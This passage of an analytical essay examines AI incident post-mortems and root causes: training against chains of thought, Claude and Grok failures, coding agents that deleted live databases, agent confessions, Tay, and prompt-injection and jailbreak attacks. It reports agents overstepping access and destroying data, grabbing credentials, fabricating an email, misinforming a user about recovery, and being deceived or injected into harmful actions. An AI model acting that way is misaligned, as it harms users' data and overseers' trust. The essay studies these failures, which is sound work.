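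Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. Anthropic had missed the same error while training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It had already found a separate error that exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then.

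### Can an investigation stop at the reward?

OpenAI calls the reward used to train ChatGPT's Nerdy personality the root cause of the model's references to goblins, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* also attributes them to the personality's training. There is a good argument for ending the analysis at the reward, because it explains why ChatGPT talked about goblins in particular. OpenAI may also have been in a hurry, but haste would not explain why the subject was goblins.

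A reward is also the deepest cause that an engineer can directly change. If the engineer removes it and trains again, the habit should weaken, and if it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. An explanation like "We should have been more careful" is much harder to test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, focuses on training pressures for a similar reason. It argues that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to "address the root cause", and it sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. With such measurements, OpenAI might have estimated how much of the goblin habit came from the Nerdy reward, instead of reporting only how often that reward favoured mentions of creatures.

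Whether the reward meets the definition of a root cause depends on which failures count as similar. If OpenAI had left the Nerdy reward in place, it would probably have kept producing mentions of goblins, and perhaps more of trolls and pigeons, so it was a root cause of that family of habits. But removing it would not prevent other rewards from having unexpected side effects. Rewarding thumbs-up clicks had nothing to do with creatures, yet OpenAI again seems to have learned what it was encouraging only after the model had reached the public.

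The argument for stopping at the reward is much weaker when developers introduced the reward by mistake. On the six-level scale, a training incentive is usually a deeper cause than a technical fault. In Anthropic's case a technical error created the incentive, so an investigator who stopped at the incentive would have missed the bug. Fixing the bug may not be enough, because Anthropic found one route by which reasoning could reach the reward function while another was still open. Three developers have scored reasoning that they did not mean to score, which suggests that the deeper problem is how they check their training setups. OpenAI's automated detector addresses that problem more directly than correcting any one run would.

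Rewards that a developer applies on purpose also depend on earlier choices. OpenAI decided to offer a Nerdy personality, to encourage it with an automatic score, to reuse the model's answers as training data, and to start training GPT-5.5 when it did. All of these decisions probably contributed to the goblins in GPT-5.5, but a post-mortem needn't treat them as equally important. Offering a playful personality was reasonable, but reusing the answers deserves more attention because it can carry any unnoticed habit into later models. Redwood Research expects faults in future models to be hard to fix because developers train those models partly on the outputs of earlier, flawed ones.

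OpenAI's release schedule is less clearly part of the explanation. GPT-5.5's training overlapped with the goblin investigation, so development moved faster than diagnosis. But the overlap doesn't show that a deadline led anyone to skip an audit, or that OpenAI would have looked harder with another month. OpenAI can presumably see the plan for GPT-5.5's training and staff messages about the November figures, which outsiders can't, so it has less excuse than they do for ending its explanation at the faulty reward.

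OpenAI says its investigation produced new tools for auditing how its models behave and fixing problems "at their root". These tools could also catch habits unrelated to goblins. The post doesn't say whether a new reward must pass such an audit before training begins, or who could delay a model that failed one.

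## Do software bugs and system prompt edits explain the failures blamed on them?

A developer has to retrain a model to remove a bad reward, but can much more quickly fix a bug in the software around the model or remove a bad line from its system prompt. If the bug or the line caused the failure, the failure should then end. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have each attributed two failures to causes of this kind. At each company the second failure resembled the first, so it can help test whether the first explanation included the root cause.

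### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's model, Claude, was giving worse answers. Anthropic first reported that an update to the software that runs the model had degraded Opus 4.1, one version of Claude, for 56.5 hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). By 9 September, it had found a second bug that had affected Sonnet 4 for almost a month, and a third that also affected Haiku 3.5 (Willison, 2025). Anthropic published its full account later that month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

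One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third bug is the most interesting for studying root causes. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks at random among the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token was sometimes missing from these candidates. For example, if "Paris" is missing after "The capital of France is", only bad options remain.

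Anthropic's engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005, for example, round to the same value in the 16-bit format but remain different in the 32-bit one, so two steps could rank different tokens first. In August 2025 Anthropic corrected the rounding and removed the workaround "because we believed we'd solved the root cause". The rounding error was a real cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a separate shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Some answers therefore got worse after the change. The engineers then replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly slower.

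Anthropic's tests had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic admitted that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and promised more sensitive ones that would run continuously on the systems serving customers.

Anthropic's post-mortem covers the three infrastructure bugs in more detail than a possible deeper cause, the difficulty of running Claude on three kinds of chip that each need their own adjustments. Readers of the post-mortem pointed to this difficulty, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic mentions the arrangement as background and explains that it needs all three kinds of chip for capacity.

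### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to three changes in the product. Developers who used the models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| What Anthropic changed | In effect | Purpose | Effect | Why testing let it through |
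|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorten waits so long that the program seemed frozen, and save tokens | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted |
| Deleted old reasoning when a user returned after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Make sessions faster and cheaper to resume | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | The bug needed an idle session, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
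| Added a word limit to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorten the output of Opus 4.7, a wordy new model | A 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | The evaluations that Anthropic ran before launch showed no decline |

Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation with each request, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic keeps recent conversations in a temporary store, or cache, to avoid reprocessing them each time. After an idle hour the conversation has left the cache and needs processing again anyway, so Anthropic decided to save computing power by dropping the old reasoning once at that point. Because of the caching bug, the software instead kept only the latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session. Claude still had a record of what it had changed in the user's files, but less and less of why. The repeated deletions also stopped later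 requests from using the cache. This probably wasted computing power, and Anthropic believes it is why some users reached their usage limits early.

The faulty code passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the post, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. If his habits are at all typical, Anthropic did too little testing of an ordinary way of using the product.

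The word limit restricted Claude to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for weeks. Engineers found the harm only when they investigated the complaints, removing lines from the system prompt one by one and running a broader set of evaluations. Those evaluations would presumably have shown the same drop before launch.

The lower reasoning effort was a different sort of failure, because testing had worked. Anthropic knew the setting would make Claude slightly less capable, judged the time saved worth it, and told users about the change in a message inside the program. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff". On the six-level scale, the account therefore traces this change to an organisational decision, while for the other two it mostly stops at missed checks.

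### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

All three changes were meant to reduce delay, cost or length, which also reduces the computing Anthropic has to do. Anthropic explains each purpose separately and never discusses what they have in common.

The day after the post-mortem came out, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a company statement that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Anthropic had also suffered outages and capped usage at busy times, and many users suspected it of rationing computing power. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) called latency, the delay before a reply, "a convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions.

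No published evidence shows that a shortage of computing capacity led to any of the three changes. Users had complained about long waits and about using up their limits, so a company with spare chips might have made the same changes. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. The second statement is true of the lower effort setting only if changing the product's default doesn't count as degrading the model. An internal estimate of how much computing each change would save, and a record of who asked for it, would help settle whether capacity played a part.

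### A user analysis that pointed to an earlier cause

Before Anthropic published its account, a detailed analysis of Claude Code's decline circulated on GitHub, a code-sharing site. LeadDev attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. The analysis's figures also appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from the user's own logs. The logs covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

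Early in this period, Claude read 6.6 files for every one it edited, but by mid-March it read only 2.0. Edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% of all edits to 33.7%. Claude's reasoning was about 67% shorter by late February, according to the document. Anthropic began hiding the reasoning in March, so later estimates rely on the length of a code attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 cases where both were available, the length of the code closely tracked the length of the reasoning.

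Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, disputed the main conclusion. He wrote that hiding the reasoning had changed only what users saw, and that someone studying the stored files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a good reply to the document's claim that hiding the reasoning coincided with worse work, but a weaker one to the estimates of reasoning length, which don't require visible text.

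Cherny also named two changes that would have affected how much Claude reasoned. One was the medium effort setting, which he defended as a "sweet spot" between intelligence on one side and delay and cost on the other. Anthropic reversed that change a month after making it. The other was adaptive thinking, which lets the model set how long it reasons and became the default on 9 February with the release of Opus 4.6. It does not appear in the post-mortem.

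Some further evidence implicates adaptive thinking. bcherny examined five conversations from a user who had kept the effort setting on high. He wrote that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and had reasoned deeply on the turns it got right. He suspected adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to some turns, and said his team was investigating. Anthropic's post-mortem would not explain these errors, since the user had avoided the lower default effort setting.

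The user analysis can't establish the cause on its own. The ratio of files read to files edited had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last days of January and the first week of February, before adaptive thinking became the default, so the ratio probably depends a lot on the work being done. The user also went from running at most three sessions at once to running ten or more. But the decline the analysis describes began in February, before the earliest change in Anthropic's account, which was made on 4 March. Anthropic could have said whether it had examined adaptive thinking and ruled it out as a cause.

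### Who could change Grok's instructions?

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to posts on the social network X, where its mistakes are public. On 14 May 2025 it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full.

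According to xAI, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m., instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit bypassed xAI's required review for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

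The company did not say who made the change, what the new instruction was, or how the person got around the review. VentureBeat pointed out that Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, but no published evidence connects him to the edit. The promised fixes are hard to judge without knowing the motive. Stricter controls on prompt edits might stop a prankster, but would do little if an employee was trying to please someone with the power to approve the edit.

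xAI had already had a warning. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". His explanation stopped at the person closest to the failure and left open why one employee could change the instructions of a public chatbot alone.

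### Grok's second failure in two months

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI edited Grok's published instructions. According to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that they also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

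xAI blamed a different set of instructions. Its statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), traces the failure to an update late on 7 July in "an upstream code path", meaning software that handles a post before it reaches the model. The update added old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use, and it stayed live for 16 hours. By testing lines separately, staff identified three that mattered. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

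This is more informative than the May statement. xAI published the lines and described their effects. In the passage Willison (2025) quoted, it said they led Grok to ignore its core values to make a reply engaging. An accident may have put these instructions back into use, but someone had written them for a product that was supposed to be blunt and entertaining. xAI explains the accident but not why it had wanted a chatbot that copied its users' tone.

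xAI did not list the published prompt's "politically incorrect" permission among the lines responsible for the failure. The Decoder reported that xAI nevertheless removed it from Grok 3 afterwards, while the prompt for Grok 4, its newer model, contained a similar permission. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports the newspaper's finding that the edits tended to favour conservative positions and that some directly followed complaints by Musk. This is good evidence that xAI used the prompt to carry out management's wishes about Grok's politics, though it doesn't show that anyone wanted the outdated lines back.

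xAI also called the cause independent of the underlying language model, which is hard to accept entirely. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Grok's training must have helped determine what it did when told to be blunt and to match the tone of extremist posts. xAI could have given the same lines and the same posts to another company's model and compared the replies, but it reported no such test.

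Within about a week, Grok 4 had two further problems, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the first incident and called itself "MechaHitler" again. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. Its system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views, yet xAI addressed the second problem by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to rely on independent analysis. A new instruction can suppress behaviour that the original prompt didn't cause, so a successful prompt edit is weak evidence that the prompt was the cause.

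### When is it reasonable to stop at the bug?

An engineer who can switch a failure on and off has better evidence than most accident investigators get. Anthropic used a short piece of code to reproduce the fault in its token-picking shortcut. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on the specialised chips. Even well-run companies ship bugs, so blaming competition for Thai characters in an English answer would be a guess. An investigator who knows only how such a fault arose and that removing it worked can reasonably stop there.

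But such a test covers only the fault in question. To look for a deeper cause, an investigator can wait to see what fails next. If the same fault returns, the fix didn't work. If a different fault gets past the same weak check, the check was probably a deeper cause that the company didn't fix. Recurrence is imperfect evidence, since companies that change their products every week will have several failures by chance, and a year without trouble may just be luck. The evidence is stronger if the company promised in its first post-mortem to repair the same check.

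Anthropic has reported no return of the 2025 bugs, but in both the 2025 and 2026 episodes its evaluations missed a decline that users had noticed. Both times, it wrote that the early complaints were hard to tell apart from "normal variation in user feedback". The evaluations it promised in 2025 were too narrow, because they were to monitor only the servers that run Claude. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, the program between the user and those servers, so the promised evaluations would not necessarily have revealed them.

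Anthropic's 2026 promises are broader. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, every system prompt edit will go through a broad set of evaluations, and changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will reach users gradually. None of these measures directly addresses how long Anthropic took to believe its users. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that the post-mortem appeared roughly seven weeks after the first change. For part of that time, according to Nolan, Anthropic implied that users were largely to blame.

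The evidence against xAI's first explanation is stronger. Bad instructions had caused public failures in February and May, and did so again in July, less than eight weeks after xAI promised better checks. The May measures targeted employees acting without permission. xAI never described the July update as unauthorised, so either its reviewers approved the update or the review didn't cover that part of the software. xAI doesn't say which, or whether anyone tested Grok's replies before the update went live. Testing a few hundred replies to hostile posts might have caught the problem, regardless of who wrote the instructions.

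A lawsuit may reveal more about why xAI lacked such a test, if it did. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to prioritise safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that his alleged warnings included the risk that Grok could spread discrimination. These are one side's claims. Grok's failures have continued. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes one in August 2026 that Grok's reply attributed to prompt injection, but a chatbot's explanation cannot replace an investigation by the company that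 runs it.

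## When is a user or an attacker named as the cause?

xAI's first explanation for Grok's failures was a person, an employee who had edited the chatbot's instructions without permission. Other companies have also named a person as the cause, usually whoever was using the AI system when it failed. Sometimes it is someone who gave an agent too much access, and sometimes it is an attacker who got a model to do harm on their behalf.

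### Three agents with too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was running a 12-day experiment with Replit's coding agent, according to NDTV. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, but the agent deleted his live database.

The AI Incident Database dates a similar deletion to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. He had given Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an API token, a string that serves as a password for software, in an unrelated file. It used the token to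 send one request to Railway, the company that hosted his data, and the live database was deleted in nine seconds.

In the third case, in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's own agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both the newspaper's findings and Amazon's reply.

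| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the agent | Lemkin said the agent had broken the freeze and then misinformed him about restoring the data | Crane blamed Cursor for rules its agent could ignore, and Railway for all-powerful tokens and deletion without confirmation | A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable" |
| Agent's maker | Replit called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" | Neither Crane nor Railway quoted an explanation from Cursor | Amazon called it "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls |
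| Model's maker | Replit's reply did not discuss the model | Anthropic had reported risky workarounds by Opus 4.6 two months earlier | Amazon's statement did not discuss the model |
| Infrastructure provider | Replit | Railway said it had received a valid request, with a token broader than the work required | Amazon |
| Corrective actions | Separate databases for development and live use, better restoration, a planning-only mode | A 48-hour undo period for deletions, and a review of how customers choose tokens | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems, and staff training |

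Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and offered a refund rather than pointing out that Lemkin had let an agent work next to live data. His main fix, separating the development and live databases, should protect live data whatever the agent tries to do. But it doesn't explain why the agent deleted anything during a freeze, and Masad promised a post-mortem to find out what had happened.

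Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's had the broadest access available. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the narrower tokens are limited in where they work, while Crane wanted limits on what a token can do. He had created his token to manage web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live system, a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete its data.

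Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Deletions through the website could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect at once. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. Railway also recovered Crane's data, which he had believed lost when he wrote his post. Railway's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" holds for permanent loss through that command, but an agent with the same token could still take a business offline until somebody noticed and undid the deletion.

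Abdelwahab wrote of the agent that a "next word predictor" will do what a next word predictor does. That can't explain this deletion, because the same model finishes most tasks without deleting a database.

In February, Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the tests it ran before release. In some of these tests, Anthropic gave the model deliberately impossible tasks on a simulated computer. Opus 4.6 frequently worked around the obstacle without asking anyone. When it could not find an email it was supposed to forward, for instance, it sometimes wrote one and sent that. Unlike earlier models, it did such things even when the system prompt discouraged them. A separate Anthropic report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during trials by the company's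 staff.

The tests differed from Crane's case in that they involved clicking through graphical programs, and Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take the most blatant shortcuts in them, including grabbing credentials. Still, Cursor and Crane both relied on written rules to restrain the model, and Anthropic had found that such rules sometimes failed. This over-eagerness was among the most common problems Anthropic found when it reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. A reward for completing tasks is an obvious possible cause. None of the accounts of the three deletions covers what training rewarded, and only Anthropic could have investigated this for Opus 4.6.

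### What "user error" leaves out

In 1943 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why American bomber pilots kept retracting their wheels after landing. The official explanation was pilot error. Chapanis noticed that the controls for the wheels and the wing flaps sat side by side and felt the same. Mechanics attached a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other, and the mistake almost disappeared. Dekker's *The Field Guide* treats human error as a symptom of trouble deeper in a system, and therefore as the place to start an investigation. Railway's tokens had a similar problem to the bomber's controls, because a customer could easily pick the dangerous kind without noticing.

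In its February 2026 reply to the Financial Times, Amazon said that the Kiro interruption resulted from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It isn't clear who the user was. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which suggests that somebody else may have set them. Kiro also requests authorisation by default before it acts, so someone either approved the deletion or had turned off the requests, and Amazon doesn't say which. Approving a clearly worded request to delete a live environment is a very different mistake from having turned off the requests months earlier because there were too many.

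Amazon is right on several points. The excessive permissions pass the counterfactual test, because the interruption would not have happened without them. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. Limiting permissions is a more dependable fix than improving an agent's judgement, because it also protects against careless engineers and stolen passwords. The affected service, which shows customers what they are spending, was minor.

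But Kiro's decision also passes the counterfactual test. Gizmodo pointed out that a person could have made the same error, but in this case none did. Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", which would be fair if an engineer working by hand had been about as likely to delete the whole environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but Amazon published no figures.

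Using agents could lead to more outages even if agents and engineers made mistakes at the same rate. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a week to live systems and one change in 10,000 causes a serious outage. They will cause one about every ten weeks. If agents have the same error rate but allow the team to make 5,000 changes a week, there will be one about every two weeks, even though a person could have caused any one of them.

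Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, but it also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would have been unnecessary if the role had been the whole problem. According to the Financial Times, AWS had treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers running them and given them the same permissions, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such changes normally require. Someone at Amazon had allowed that arrangement. The company wrote an internal post-mortem, which may well have given its staff a fuller explanation than the public received.

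Three weeks later Amazon used the phrase again. After a run of outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". That outage had at least four causes: an outdated internal wiki, an AI tool that inferred inaccurate advice from it, an engineer who followed the advice, and Amazon systems that let the error spread further than it should have. Calling this user error identifies only the engineer's part, and it is hard to see how the AI tool's inaccurate advice is unrelated to AI.

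Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document for a meeting on outages at Amazon first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back months. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have been a cover-up or a correction, since Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that the newspaper later corrected some of its claims. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of the newspaper's report, says junior and mid-level engineers would afterwards need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement.

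Management decisions may also have contributed. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had steered its engineers towards Kiro and away from outside tools that some of them preferred, and Roytburg notes that the company had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. Neither fact shows why one engineer let Kiro work unsupervised in December. To connect either one to that decision, an investigator would need evidence such as a usage target the engineer was trying to meet or a reviewer's job left unfilled.

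### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted his data. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing", and put the confession in his headline. Lemkin had got a similar answer from Replit's agent, which scored the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when asked and, according to Tom's Hardware, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

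A language model has no separate record of its motives to look up, so it generates such a reply like any other text, from the conversation so far. By the time Crane asked, that conversation contained the rules, the deletion and messages from an angry customer. An apology that lists the broken rules is a very likely continuation, regardless of what happened inside the model when it sent the command.

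Parts of a confession can still be useful. Crane could check the agent's statement that nobody had asked it to delete anything against the log, but the log can't confirm "I guessed", which is a claim about why the agent acted. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back; Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. If an agent can be wrong about whether a backup works, readers have little reason to trust its claim that it panicked.

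*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 with its internal workings. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the results. When the researchers asked how it got 95, its answer described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. The model had probably learned to explain addition by a different method from the one it uses.

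Models can sometimes detect their own internal activity. In later experiments, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time. That is a remarkable research result, but the rate is too low for an investigator to rely on a model's account of itself.

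The agent's chain of thought from before the deletion is a better source, though it can be incomplete too. An investigator could also rebuild the situation in a sandbox, run it a few hundred times with and without the token in the unrelated file, or with the rules worded differently, and count the deletions. Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. In the system card for Mythos 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware, as it acts, that it is crossing a line. A similar analysis of Opus 4.6 might show whether "I guessed" was true. If the model had represented the deletion as forbidden and gone ahead, better documentation from Railway would probably not have stopped it.

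The confession also drew attention to the part of the incident that is hardest to fix. Crane's remedies mostly concern tokens, confirmations and backups, and he observed that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". He left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

### From Tay to an espionage campaign

An attacker is a more convincing culprit than a careless user because an attacker intends harm. Microsoft blamed attackers after its chatbot Tay learned to post racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter within a day of its launch. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He added that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", for which it took full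 responsibility.

Lee did not say what the oversight was. PCWorld noted at the time that he hadn't explained how the attack worked either, though many people believed that Tay was learning from whatever users told it. The closest he came to explaining it was saying that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people. If Tay literally worked that way, the decision to let it learn from anonymous strangers in public was a deeper cause than the strangers' behaviour. Lee gave one clue to why that decision had seemed safe, which was that Microsoft already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users and no comparable trouble. That was reasonable evidence, but the internet in China was very different from the one Tay was released on.

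Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, is far more detailed. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. The group tried about thirty targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. People chose the targets, whereas in the later cases models attacked outside systems without anyone asking them to.

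Unlike Lee, Anthropic explained in general terms why its model had cooperated. The attackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. That explains Claude's behaviour during the campaign, but not whether its training had prepared it well enough for such deception. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and people who want help with a crime can be expected to lie about it. In its report, Anthropic doesn't say how well Claude had resisted such lies in tests before its release, or how much of the campaign had taken place before the company noticed. Outsiders can't easily find out, because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account.

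Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the victims, worked with the authorities and improved its classifiers, which are separate programs that flag suspicious use. On the six-level scale, these are repairs to a missed check. The company had responded similarly, with bans and a new classifier, to a case it reported in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Two serious abuses of the same product within a few months suggest that the explanation should cover the product as well as its abusers, though the second case doesn't necessarily mean that the first repair failed. The spies may have started before it was in place, and a well-funded state group is harder to spot than one extortionist.

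Kevin McLaughlin reported in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker had slipped code into Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, instructing it to delete data from customers' computers. This prompt injection was unusual because the instructions arrived inside the product rather than in a web page or file that the agent read. In its July 2025 security bulletin, AWS traced the intrusion to a token with more access than it should have had, and said it had replaced the token. It also said that an error in the hacker's code had stopped the instructions from running, so no customer lost anything.

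The bulletin explains well how the hacker got in, but not whether Q Developer would have obeyed the hacker's instructions. AWS might reply that this hardly matters once an outsider can alter the software itself. But the hacker evidently expected an assistant with access to a customer's files to erase them when told to, and only a typing mistake kept this from being tested. Nine months later, the PocketOS incident involved both an over-broad token and an agent willing to use it, but no hacker.

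### Can an account stop at the attacker?

Without the spies there would have been no campaign, so a report that left them out would be incomplete. Developers can also reply that they could not have removed the underlying weakness, because nobody knows how to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in its design reliably separates them. The agency warned that the problem may never be fully solved.

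Developers have been fairly open about the remaining risk of prompt injection. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) reported that a determined automated attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with its new safeguards. It called this a "meaningful risk" and said that no browser agent is immune. A month later, in a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. The post described an attack, found by OpenAI's automated tester, in which a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

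A low attack success rate protects less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that adding filters around a safety-trained model cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through every level within a week. The company had said in advance that the filters might not stop every attack.

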